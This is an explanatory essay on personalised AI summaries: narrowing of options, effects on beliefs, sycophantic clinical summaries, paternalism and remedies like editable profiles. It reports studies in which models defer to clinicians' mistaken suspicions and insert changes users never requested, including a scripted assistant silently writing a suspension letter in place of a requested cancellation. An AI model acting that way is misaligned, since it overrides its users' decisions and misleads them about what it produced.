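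A summary is safer than a feed in one respect, because it has a definite source. Dana can open the source if she has doubts, and researchers can compare it with the summary and list what is missing. It is much harder to list everything a feed could have shown her.

### Different emphasis for different readers

Models can change the emphasis of a text considerably while keeping to the same facts. In *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), models wrote encyclopedia articles from memory, on some topics taking the role of a left-leaning, neutral or conservative editor. GPT-5-mini's three articles about the Malay people agreed on the main facts, but the left-leaning one contained 13 matches with a list of words the researchers associated with that outlook, compared with 2 in the neutral one. The accuracy of checkable claims varied by at most 3.6 percentage points between editors.

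The word lists are a crude measure, since the 13 matches included "kinship" and "rulers". Even with explicit instructions to take a side, only 37 of 648 comparisons showed a reliable difference in the expected direction. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, so it has to infer a reader's outlook.

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization Double Binds*, studied personalisation in ordinary accounts. They first surveyed 1,200 Americans about when they would want a chatbot to personalise its answers. Of those asked, 66% wanted this for a question about what to make for dinner, but only 21% wanted it for help with Python code. On average, people wanted personalisation for 48.5% of requests for advice and 34.9% of requests for information. A request for a summary is probably closer to a request for information.

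The researchers then had 800 people paste 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and send back the answers. Seven questions asked for five recommendations each, such as films or haircuts. The researchers measured personalisation as the share of a person's recommendations that fell outside the five most common ones. By this measure, the chatbots usually personalised more than people wanted. But a chatbot can give the same person different answers on different days, and the measure counts this random variation as personalisation.

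Some answers hardly varied. When people asked ChatGPT for cuisines, 378 of the 387 usable answers included both Italian and Mexican, and only four included Ethiopian. These answers were narrow because they lacked personalisation, and the survey suggests that people wanted more personalisation for this question.

Most comparisons by race or gender showed no significant difference. However, both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini's suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods also differed by gender.

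The results for simulated users were very different. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" to the question, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to 100% of simulated Black users and 6% of simulated White users. In the real accounts, only one of the 400 ChatGPT users got that recommendation, although half of them were Black. Simulations can therefore show how a model can use a personal detail, but they can greatly exaggerate how often it does so in practice.

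The real answers date from spring 2025, and chatbots have since begun to draw on more of a user's past conversations. The researchers also compared demographic groups, but differences in reading history might matter more than differences in race or gender. Still, of the three claims, the one that readers see different things has the best support for summaries, partly because products such as Gmail's AI Inbox are designed to show different users different things. The usual size of these differences is unknown.

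### Fewer kinds of information

The most direct test of narrowing is PRISK, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They combined 50 invented users with 100 open-ended requests for advice, such as how to earn extra income. For each request, they pooled the answers that models gave to all the users, which produced a list of about 20 options. They then marked which options would be useful to each user and measured how many of those the user was actually offered:

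useful-item recall = useful options offered ÷ all useful options

If ten options would be useful to someone and the model's response includes four, recall is 40%. The researchers tested 13 models with and without a profile of the user, and with and without records of related past conversations. The table shows the average across the models.

| What the model received | Useful-item recall |
|---|---|
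| Only the question | 81% |
| Question and past conversations | 55% |
| Question and profile | 43% |
| Question, profile and past conversations | 40% |

The models offered users about half as many useful options when given both kinds of personal information as when given none. The profile accounted for more of this reduction. It covered ten attributes, including age, gender, profession, health and a stated preference, and the omissions partly followed stereotypes. When users asked about extra income, the models steered those aged 22 or under towards online surveys and other small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts. They were less likely to mention consulting to users in poor health.

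In a regression on 800 of the study's records, the estimated effect was only about 5.5 percentage points for a profile and 2.5 for past conversations. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the table, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The study may also overstate the effect because it put a complete profile directly into the prompt, much like the simulations that exaggerated differences in film recommendations.

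Lower recall isn't always worse for the user either. Four well-chosen ideas for extra income may be more helpful than eight, and recall doesn't reflect whether the best idea comes first. But this doesn't justify leaving out consulting because someone is unwell.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the narrowing by having models first consider whether they needed the personal information to answer the question. This worked well against irrelevant remarks, such as telling a retired police officer that GDP is like crime statistics. On a scale where 100 means no such remarks, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91.0. But its recall of useful items rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83.0% when it had no personal information.

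The researchers conclude that a profile affects which answers a model considers, even when the model doesn't mention the profile. There may also be a simpler reason. Someone's age and job are relevant to how they could earn extra money, so a model that checks whether it needs the profile can reasonably conclude that it does. It might work better for the model to check which useful options it has left out.

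PRISK tested answers and lists of advice, so it doesn't show that personalised summaries are narrower than generic ones. A summary's content has to come from the source, which gives it less freedom than an answer, but it also has to leave most of the source out. The same measure would work well for summaries. Researchers could list the points in Dana's pension report that would be useful to her, then count how many appear in a generic summary and in a personalised one of the same length.

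Readers also do some of the narrowing themselves. Liu and colleagues had 102 Americans use a political news recommender in late 2021. Half could only vote articles up or down, while the others could also adjust the topics and political stance the system had inferred for them. Both groups steered the system towards less politically diverse news. Since everyone used a personalised system, the study can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of the readers' own tastes.

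Readers also differ in how much they want the news to agree with them. Liu and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Munson and Resnick in which some people, but not all, were more satisfied when most of the articles agreed with their views. A system that assumes everyone wants agreement will therefore narrow the news for some readers who would have preferred variety.

It is therefore plausible that personalised summaries show readers fewer kinds of things, but no one has yet demonstrated it. Dana also wants some narrowing, since she asked for a summary that focuses on fees. Narrowing is harmful when it leaves out things that would have been useful to her.

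### Effects on beliefs

The evidence that personalised summaries harm people's beliefs is even weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite. Xia and colleagues collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. The summaries toned down slanted or emotional articles much more often than they added slant or emotion to neutral ones.

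| Quality of the article | Toned down when present | Added when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Someone who reads only partisan news might therefore get a milder version of it from summaries. But the summaries toned down 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans and only 22.6% of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues think this difference may reflect how the original articles expressed their views. The audit also compared the browsers' summaries with the source articles, not with other readers' summaries, so it doesn't show how a reader's profile would affect them.

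A profile could undo some of this moderation. In another part of PRISK, invented users with strong opinions on a subject asked neutral questions about it. One was a pragmatist who found German idealism deliberately obscure and asked how to evaluate the philosopher Hegel. GPT-5.4 wrote that Hegel often seems to "turn insight into fog" and called his reputation inflated. When the researchers reversed users' preferences, 94.8% of the responses they tested switched to the opposite side.

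*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* showed, in an experiment on health topics, that slanted summaries can also affect what people think. If an assistant slants its summaries towards what Dana already believes, she may well come to believe it more strongly. But the evidence for each step of this argument comes from a different experiment, and the profiles in PRISK contained much blunter statements of opinion than an ordinary reading history would. Chopra and colleagues let people choose the slant of their own news summaries and detected no effect on polarisation. It is reasonable to worry that personalised summaries make people's beliefs worse, but there is not yet direct evidence that they do.

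### When a summary confirms a doctor's suspicion

The worry is most serious in medicine, where one wrong belief can injure a patient. In January 2024, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan warned about what they called sycophantic summaries in the medical journal *JAMA*. *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations* (McDonald, 2024) quotes their concern that such summaries could emphasise "facts that comport with clinicians' preexisting suspicions".

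They based this partly on a small demonstration, described in EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*. They had ChatGPT summarise a hypothetical patient's earlier hospital admissions, and the summary changed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia.

A simple calculation shows how such a summary can mislead without containing a single false statement. Suppose that a patient's record contains ten relevant findings. Five of them each double the odds of pneumonia and five halve them, all independently of one another. The doctor starts with even odds, and the full record would leave them even. But the doctor reads a summary with only four findings and treats them as a fair sample. (The numbers are invented.)

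| Findings for pneumonia | Findings against | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 0 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

If the summary favours findings that fit pneumonia because the doctor already suspected it, the doctor may mistake the summary for independent support. A doctor who knew how the findings had been selected could allow for this.

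Later experiments, which tested diagnoses rather than summaries, have confirmed that models adjust to what a doctor suspects. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model received a case alone, with an expert's reasoning, or with the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis even when given a clinician's view.

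The expert's reasoning made models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to list the correct diagnosis, though some of this gain came from copying. The misguided reasoning had a smaller effect, making them 5.4 points less likely to list it on average. Some of the stronger models largely resisted the misguided reasoning, and the drop ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to none for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

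Everett, Bunning and colleagues found a similar pattern with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% when the AI did. The AI was still useful even though it partly echoed the doctors. Those who went first and then consulted it scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources.

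A model's accuracy can also depend on who seems to be speaking. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave models a wrong diagnosis and attributed it to either a clinician or a layperson, changing nothing else. Accuracy was 64.9% with the clinician and 71.8% with the layperson. A profile that identifies the reader as a doctor might therefore make an assistant more likely to defer to the doctor's mistakes.

Doctors are also influenced by what they read. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which half of 44 physicians received some faulty AI recommendations and the other half received only error-free ones. The first group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower. But this may happen less in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that found no detectable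 difference between the notes of doctors who had an AI assessment before seeing the patient and the notes of those who didn't. That is good evidence that doctors weren't routinely copying the AI, but a comparison of notes could easily miss an occasional serious error.

Together, these experiments make Goodman, Yi and Morgan's warning credible, but none tested it directly. Researchers could do so by summarising the same record for doctors with different suspicions, some of them wrong, and comparing both the findings each summary includes and the diagnoses the doctors make.

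Omissions are common enough to make such a test worthwhile. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians checked 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays and agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of them. A focus can also exclude information before the writing starts. In the system described in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, GPT-4o first picks the notes most relevant to the patient's main complaint, so information found only in the other notes can't reach the summary.

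Focused summaries have benefits, however. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for patients with heart failure that cover a fixed set of topics and link to the original notes. Physicians who used them often reviewed records faster without becoming less accurate. Because the topics are fixed, what a physician currently suspects has less effect on what appears, although choosing topics for heart failure already assumes that heart failure is what matters.

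Doctors can also help by saying when they only suspect something. When Lopez and colleagues stated the clinician's uncertainty in the prompt, three recent models regained the accuracy they had lost to misguided reasoning and still benefited from expert reasoning.

A doctor who asks for a summary focused on pneumonia has stated a priority, so the summary can become one-sided without the assistant inferring anything. Following the request is usually the best rule for Dana's fees, but here it could leave out findings that would change the doctor's mind.

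## When a system puts first what it thinks the reader needs

An assistant could add the findings that count against pneumonia even though the doctor didn't ask for them. It could also open Dana's summary with the deadline, because losing a guarantee is worse than paying higher fees. Either way, it would act on a view of what the reader needs, which may differ from what the reader asked for. People who object to this often call it paternalism.

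### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Doing something to a person, or failing to do it, is paternalistic if three conditions hold:

1. It interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The person hasn't consented.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit the person or promote their interests or values.

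Suppose the assistant silently moves the deadline to the top of Dana's summary. The first condition is the hardest to apply, because all four items are still there and nobody has forced her to do anything. Dworkin doesn't think a health warning on a cigarette packet interferes with a smoker's autonomy, and a prominent deadline looks similar. But he does think that withholding information a person has a right to have interferes with their autonomy. Omitting an item can withhold such information, and putting it last isn't very different when Dana has only a 0.1 chance of reading it closely.

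Dworkin also discusses a test under which hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if they would reject it on learning about it and it would then stop working. Dana might be glad to see the deadline first once she understood why, but she might well object to seeing ethical holdings first. The first condition in *Internal and External Paternalism* is broader and also covers interfering with someone's decision-making, so reordering could meet it more easily.

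The silent change meets the second condition, since Dana can't consent to something she doesn't know about. A standing instruction would make a difference. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) describes a programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code, in order to learn. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Similarly, if Dana had told her assistant always to put deadlines first, it would be following her own rule.

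The third condition depends on why the assistant changes the order, which in practice usually means why its designers made it do so. Leading with whatever keeps Dana reading serves the company's interests. Leading with ethical holdings because she seems to want them is a guess about her wishes and may be a mistake. Adding the findings against pneumonia mainly protects the patient, so it isn't purely for the doctor's good. Leading with the deadline because Dana needs to know about it does meet the condition.

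The silent change is therefore at most mildly paternalistic, and whether it is paternalistic at all depends on how broadly the first condition applies. Dana could still reasonably complain that the assistant ignored her request.

### Better means or different ends

Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects the means people choose for their own ends, from strong paternalism, which also overrules the ends. A weak paternalist would make people wear seat belts if they really prefer safety to convenience, whereas a strong paternalist would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if they really prefer the wind in their hair.

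If Dana wants a secure retirement, telling her about the deadline helps her get something she already wants. Putting ethical holdings first on the grounds that responsible savers should care about them replaces her priorities with someone else's. In both cases, it also matters whether the assistant fills a gap in her request or overrides it.

| | Fills a gap in the request | Overrides the request |
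|---|---|---|
| Serves Dana's own ends | Adds the deadline after fees and returns | Puts the deadline before fees |
| Replaces her ends | Adds advice to invest more responsibly | Puts ethical holdings first because she ought to care about them |

Adding the deadline after fees and returns is the easiest choice to defend. Adding advice about responsible investing also keeps to her order of priorities, but it is a lecture she didn't ask for.

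An assistant can't always tell which kind of help it is giving. If Dana has already decided to move her pension elsewhere, the guarantee may be worthless to her, and urging her to protect it would work against her plans. To serve someone's goals, a system has to identify them correctly, and it can infer them wrongly.

### Where to put the deadline

In the earlier example, Dana would have given the deadline a weight of 0.50 if she had known about it. But the assistant can't be sure, because she may have no guarantee to lose. In that case, the weights based on her request may be about right. The table scores four possible summaries under both assumptions, using the same invented weights and reading chances as before.

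| Order of the summary | Score if the deadline matters to her | Score if her stated weights are right |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, fees, returns, ethical holdings | 0.724 | 0.485 |
| Fees, deadline, returns, ethical holdings | 0.644 | 0.705 |
| Fees, returns, deadline, ethical holdings | 0.530 | 0.750 |
| Fees, returns, ethical holdings | 0.396 | 0.765 |

Leaving the deadline out is a poor choice. Compared with putting it third, omitting it gains only 0.015 if the deadline is unimportant and loses 0.134 if it matters. Dana only said what should come first, so omitting the deadline also goes beyond her request. Leaving it out to spare her worry would be paternalistic too, much like a doctor hiding a diagnosis.

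Putting the deadline first scores highest if the deadline matters and by far the lowest if it doesn't. By these scores, putting it first is best if the chance that it matters is above about 73%, and putting it second is best if the chance is between 28% and 73%. Putting it higher than third is therefore often best, but the scores don't include the value to Dana of an assistant that follows her instructions.

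The assistant may be able to follow her instructions and still make sure she sees the deadline, because order is only one way to emphasise something. It could keep the deadline third and write a short, direct sentence such as "You could lose your guarantee unless you act by 30 June." If this raised her chance of reading the item closely from 0.3 to 0.8 without distracting her from the others, the summary would score 0.780 when the deadline matters, which is better than leading with it, and any chance above about 0.69 would be enough. Wording alone may not have such a large effect, but the assistant should try it before changing the order she asked for.

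An example from John Stuart Mill supports this approach. Someone is about to cross a damaged bridge, and there is no way to warn them. A soft paternalist, as Dworkin uses the term, would hold the person back only to find out whether they know about the danger, then respect their choice. A hard paternalist might stop them even if they knew. Dana's assistant can warn her, so soft paternalism gives it good reason to mention the deadline but little reason to decide the summary's order for her. An exception might be a deadline tonight, if she often reads only the first line.

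*SIGMA (2026)*, a paper about training models to follow a written specification, includes a similar principle. If a request carries risks the person may not have considered, the model should make them clear and then respect the person's choice.

### Unwanted reminders and sensitive guesses

Suppose Dana has told the assistant she doesn't want reminders. A reminder usually tells people something they already know, but the deadline would be news to her, so her instruction may not cover it. The assistant could mention it once after the items she asked for, or ask what she meant. If she then said she wasn't interested, it should drop the subject. If she had said from the start that she knew about the guarantee and didn't want to hear about it, her instruction would have covered the deadline.

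Guesses about health need more caution. Suppose Dana's emails mention several hospital appointments, and the assistant puts at the top the fund's rules on early retirement through ill health. The information could be valuable if she is seriously ill, but the appointments might be for someone else or for something minor. Zaman and Hoque found ChatGPT making similar mistakes.

Even a correct guess could upset Dana, and might reveal her illness to anyone who saw the screen. *Behavior Latticing (2026)*, which describes a system that infers people's motivations, lists paternalism and the discomfort of being "perceived" by an AI among the risks. If the report changes the rules on ill health, the assistant could include a line about this for any member, without guessing about Dana's health.

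It is harder to justify changing the summary because of a guess about the reader's mood. Suppose the assistant infers that Dana is anxious, so it moves the fall in returns to the end and calls it "a modest dip". This overrides her request to see returns second. It also puts keeping her calm ahead of helping her understand her pension, although an anxious person may especially want the full facts. If she had asked for bad news in gentle language, the softer wording would be fine as long as it was accurate.

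### When leaving something out improves a decision

A well-meaning sender can sometimes help a reader decide better by withholding useful information. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) presents a mathematical model of this. In the model, the sender and the reader both want the reader to make a good decision, but only the reader also wants to limit the effort of taking in information. The reader can ignore some of what the sender provides.

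When there is only one issue, such as whether Dana must act to keep her guarantee, full information is always best because it can only help her tell yes from no. But when there are several issues, she may put her effort into one that matters less for her decision. The sender can then get her to pay more attention to the others by withholding information about that one.

*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) uses the example of a teacher and a student to work out what to withhold. The correct answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can answer with any number from −1 to 1, and loses marks equal to the square of the answer's distance from the correct one. The teacher wants only to maximise the student's marks.

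In this model, the student will pay full attention if every neighbouring pair of the teacher's messages satisfies this condition:

(difference between the student's answers)² ≥ κ × (distance between the student's beliefs)²

Here κ is the effort of paying attention. The squared distance between two beliefs is the sum of the squared differences in their probabilities for true, false and uncertain. The condition means that telling two messages apart must improve the student's answers enough to be worth the effort.

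Suppose we apply the model to 24 questions, with eight of each kind. If the teacher reveals every answer, "true" and "uncertain" lead to answers of 1 and 0, and the squared distance between the beliefs is 2. The student is therefore fully attentive only if κ is at most 0.5. If κ is higher, the student stops tracking which answers are uncertain and treats half of them as probably true and half as probably false.

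The teacher can respond by downplaying, which means presenting some true and false answers as uncertain. If the teacher does this with one of each, the student knows that eight of the ten answers marked uncertain really are. This makes "uncertain" less distinct from "true" and "false", and the squared distance falls to 1.46. The student now pays full attention up to a cost of about 0.68.

The teacher can also exaggerate, that is, present uncertain answers as true or false. If the teacher presents all eight as true, the student has only two messages to tell apart and is fully attentive up to a cost of 1.5. The student knows that half of the answers marked true are uncertain, and so answers 0.5 to each of them.

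| What the teacher does | Marks lost when κ = 0.68 | Marks lost when κ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals every answer | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Downplays just enough to keep full attention | About 2 | About 9 |
| Presents all uncertain answers as true | 4 | 4 |

Downplaying is better when the cost of attention is fairly low, because the teacher has to disguise only a few answers. But each disguised answer loses the student a full mark, and the teacher has to disguise more of them as that cost rises. From a cost of about 0.86, exaggerating is better. It causes more mistakes, but each one loses only a quarter of a mark. Above 1.5, the teacher has to present some uncertain answers as true and others as false, and above 2 the student stops attending altogether.

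The model shows that leaving out useful information can improve a summary. In principle, this could justify dropping ethical holdings from Dana's summary so that she pays more attention to the deadline. But the teacher knows the correct answers and how the exam awards marks, whereas Dana's assistant has no information about how much she cares about ethical holdings, so it can't determine whether dropping them would improve her decision.

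The student also knows how the teacher selects and disguises answers, and can allow for this. Dana usually doesn't know this about her assistant. If it told her that an uncertain gain was certain, she would probably believe it.

The teacher's strategy looks good partly because the model leaves out the student's effort when judging it. At a cost of 0.68, downplaying reduces the marks lost from 5.3 to 2, but increases the student's effort from 3.6 to 8.6 in the same units. By the student's own standard, which counts both, the total rises from about 9.0 to 10.6. Withholding information can never make the student better off by that standard, because a student with full information can always choose to ignore some of it. The paper's keywords include "paternalistic information design", which seems a fair description. Leaving out the reader's effort is particularly awkward for summaries, since people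 often ask for a summary to save effort.

### The argument against overriding the reader

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes two objections to paternalism. One is that allowing it does more harm than good in the long run, and the other is that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its effects. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, discusses Mill's reasons for thinking that it does harm. Applied to Dana's summary, these objections give the following argument:

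1. Dana cares more about her own welfare than the assistant's maker does.
2. She knows her feelings and circumstances better than the assistant does.
3. If the assistant overrides her for her own good, it will therefore often do so wrongly.
4. Even when the assistant is right, she is entitled to decide what to put first in her own affairs.

So the assistant should not override her request for her own good.

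The first premise is usually true. Lichtenberg jokes that Mill forgot about people's mothers, but a software company is a much weaker counterexample than a mother. The second is true of Dana's feelings, such as how much she minds higher fees, but not always of her circumstances, as the deadline shows.

This exception limits the argument but doesn't defeat it, because the assistant can give her the information it has. The third premise also doesn't require that overriding always goes wrong. If a system can't reliably recognise when overriding would help, a strict rule against it may work better than deciding case by case. Balepur and colleagues found that language models couldn't reliably predict users' complaints, which supports such a rule.

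Experiments by Yang suggest that models sometimes override people. Six models each talked with a simulated executive for ten rounds about a company's removal of an employee. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the position they had reached together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided it in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Five of the models also received the requests without the earlier conversation, and they complied every time. Of the 197 documents the models provided after a conversation, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't asked for. These results are evidence of overriding but not necessarily of paternalism, because they don't show that the models were trying to do the executive good.

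Yang also tested how people respond, using an assistant with scripted replies. The 360 participants decided to withdraw from an imaginary investment and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For one group of 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. The whole letter was on the screen, but 45 of them sent it. On average, this group didn't think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than people who got the letter they had asked for did.

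Of those 45 people, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, so they may have accepted the change or come to agree with it. The other 11 still wanted to cancel. Many participants were probably undecided, since 43% of those who got the right letter also ended up preferring suspension. Even so, the experiment suggests that people can miss an unannounced change in an important document, and a change in the order of a summary is probably even easier to miss.

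Openly raising a concern has a drawback too. When the assistant first asked whether people wanted its opinion, 61% sent a letter, compared with 88% when it just complied. Every letter from those who were asked was a cancellation, though. Yang therefore recommends saving such questions for decisions with high enough stakes. An irreversible loss of a pension guarantee would probably qualify, but a change in ethical holdings probably wouldn't.

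The fourth premise doesn't depend on how often the assistant is wrong. People who care only about results will reject it and want the assistant to override Dana whenever the expected benefit is large enough, while people who give great weight to autonomy will accept it even at some cost to her pension. Both can support telling her about the deadline, because that leaves the decision with her. The argument therefore supports keeping fees first, but not withholding information she lacks.

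### If no order is neutral

A defender of reordering can reply that something has to come first, so every summary steers its reader. Lichtenberg supports this reply with a story from the legal scholar William Simon. As a young lawyer, Simon advised a woman charged with leaving the scene of a minor accident on whether to accept a plea deal. He explained the advantages of accepting, then the disadvantages, and concluded that the deal "wouldn't be total justice". She decided to refuse it. After a colleague went over the same considerations in a different order, said a little more about the remote risk of jail, and left out the remark about justice, she accepted the deal.

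The story doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the wording and the speaker also changed. But it makes it plausible that two honest presentations of the same facts can lead to different decisions.

Lichtenberg also discusses a cafeteria manager who must decide where to put the food, knowing that the arrangement affects what people choose. This is a standard example of a nudge, a way of presenting choices that steers people without removing any options. Putting the food out at random would steer people too. The manager can't arrange the food to match what people would choose "on their own" if that choice depends on the arrangement. Lichtenberg concludes that nudging is often unavoidable, so it can't always be wrong.

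Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, accept that people's surroundings always influence them, but argue that anyone who deliberately tries to change behaviour takes on extra responsibilities. An accidental arrangement can do as much harm as a deliberate one, so a well-intentioned choice may still be better than chance. But readers can fairly expect someone who chooses an order for a purpose to explain that purpose.

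The lack of a neutral order also doesn't make all orders equally good. Lichtenberg describes an online experiment on organ donation in which 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to make a choice, 79% chose to donate. None of these arrangements is perfectly neutral, but the opt-out result was much closer than the opt-in result to what people chose when they had to decide.

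Putting fees first also influences Dana, because it makes her less likely to read as far as the deadline. But she can check that order against her request, and if the assistant kept the report's order instead, she could at least check it against the report. If the assistant infers an order without telling her, she has nothing to check it against. The assistant is therefore more accountable to her when it follows the order she asked for, even though every order influences her.

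Dworkin makes a similar point about the cafeteria, where customers can see where the food is but may not realise that someone put it there to improve their diet, whereas the purpose of a warning on a cigarette packet is obvious. Being open about a nudge doesn't necessarily make it less effective. In a study of end-of-life care that he describes, telling people about a default didn't weaken its effect.

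*Manipulation, Salience, and Nudges* argues that making a fact more noticeable is manipulative if it gives the fact more prominence than its importance to the decision deserves, but not if it merely highlights something true and important. By this standard, drawing attention to the deadline is fine if Dana has a guarantee to lose.

However, someone still has to judge how important the fact is, and may not do so impartially. In experiments that Dworkin describes, people on the left generally supported a nudge when the example served a liberal cause and opposed it when the example served a conservative one, and people on the right did the reverse. Designers may be just as lenient about summaries that emphasise what they consider important, so their confidence that an order is good for Dana is a weak reason to replace the one she asked for.

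## Showing readers the inference and letting them correct it

If an assistant reorders Dana's summary without telling her, she can't object to the inference behind the new order. One compromise is to keep the inference but show it to her so that she can confirm or change it. The assistant can show it either in her stored profile, before writing the summary, or in the summary itself.

| Form | What Dana might see |
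|---|---|
| Editable profile | "Interested in ethical investing", with buttons to edit or delete it |
| Proposed focus | "I'll cover fees, then returns, then ethical holdings. Any changes?" |
| Reason beside an item | "Ethical holdings (you read three articles about these in May)" |
| Common core | An opening that every member of the fund gets, then a part chosen for her |
| Switch | A button that produces the summary without her profile |

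### Editing the profile

An editable profile is the most direct remedy for wrong inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. The participants rated 215 of these inferences and considered 77% accurate. The tool made one mistake by applying a detail from a job description to the participant who had pasted it, and another by treating a single request as a habit.

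The tool linked each inference to the messages it was based on, and participants used these links to work out what had gone wrong and what to do about it. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT's own profiles may contain more or fewer mistakes.

An accurate profile entry can still cause problems. Participants rated 166 inferences accurate but saw little use in the system knowing 23 of them. If Dana sees "interested in ethical investing" in her profile, she will probably leave it there because it's true. She would object to the assistant putting that interest ahead of fees, but the profile doesn't mention this. An entry such as "mention ethical holdings, but after whatever she asks for" would give her something more useful to check.

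Some participants also wanted inferences to expire, which would help when interests change. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a partial version, in which ChatGPT changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense after the trip. But Dana's interest in ethical investing has no known end date. And if her summaries created that interest, the profile is accurate, and editing it won't restore her earlier priorities. A dated history could at least show her that the interest began after the assistant started putting the subject first in her summaries.

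Editing a profile is useful only if it changes the summary, and research on film recommendations shows that it may not. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to viewers' profiles asking for more or less of a topic, then had a system rank 100 films, half of them on that topic. They measured the chance that a random film on the topic ranked above a random film not on the topic.

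| How the system ranked films | After asking for more | After asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scored each film | +4.8 points | −2.7 points |
| Similarity between the profile and the film's description | +6.4 points | +4.7 points |

With the second method, people who asked for less of a topic got more of it, probably because a sentence such as "does not want to see Mystery movies" makes the profile more similar to descriptions of mysteries.

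Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, found a different failure. When they changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers, the system's predicted ratings rose by similar amounts for romance, action and crime films, and crime films moved up an average of only four places out of 330. They had trained the system to predict ratings, and it seems to have used profiles mainly to estimate how generously each person rates films. A system trained to rank films would probably respond better to such a change.

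Neither study tested summaries, but Dana could have the same experience. She might delete "ethical investing", see it disappear from her profile, and still get a summary that puts ethical holdings first. If the system rewrote the summary as soon as she made a change, she could see whether the change had worked.

Deletion may also be incomplete. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option leaves the original source in place, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The memory summary may not show everything, so Dana could remove all she sees there and still get a personalised summary based on something she can't see.

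Even a more thorough deletion can leave traces, because a conversation may already have influenced other stored information. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed exchanges from a model's working memory of a conversation. The model revealed fewer of the deleted answers than when it was only told to forget them, but a test could still tell the edited memory apart from one that had never held the exchanges.

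### Approving a focus and reading the reasons

Seeing a proposed focus lets Dana correct a wrong inference before it affects the summary. Her response also applies to this particular report, whereas a profile covers her interests in general. Balepur and colleagues' research tool works this way, and Lam and colleagues let people choose among inferred goals.

A proposal can also mention content the reader doesn't know about, such as the deadline, but only if the assistant has already picked it out. A proposal is itself a very short summary, so it leaves things out too.

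Showing a reason beside an item makes it harder for the assistant to override a request unnoticed. The reason should also include what the item displaced. "You read three articles about these in May" sounds sensible, so Dana might not notice that fees have dropped to third place. "Placed above fees, which you asked for first, because you read three articles about these in May" makes the conflict obvious.

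However, the stated reasons may be incomplete. ChatGPT can list the chats, memories and files that contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor". Readers can also miss a label. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* describes an experiment on health searches in which about 20% of participants were wrong about whether their page had included an AI summary, possibly because its label was small. And when the assistant leaves an item out, there is nowhere to show the reason.

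### A common core and a switch

Including the same core information in every summary limits how far a profile can narrow it. If every fund member's summary covers fees, returns and the deadline, a wrong guess about Dana can affect only the rest of the summary. Members can also discuss what they have all read.

Someone still has to choose the core items, and their choice may be poor or self-serving. A fixed opening could also override the request of a member who asked for ethical holdings first. A better design would guarantee that the core items appear and let each reader's request determine the order.

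The switch lets readers turn off personalisation, and ChatGPT already has one. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users can choose an "Unpersonalized" chat, which doesn't use memory, custom instructions or plugins. They must choose it before their first message. Removing the profile is probably more reliable than telling the model to be careful with it, since the models in PRISK recovered few of the missing options when they began by considering whether they needed the personal information.

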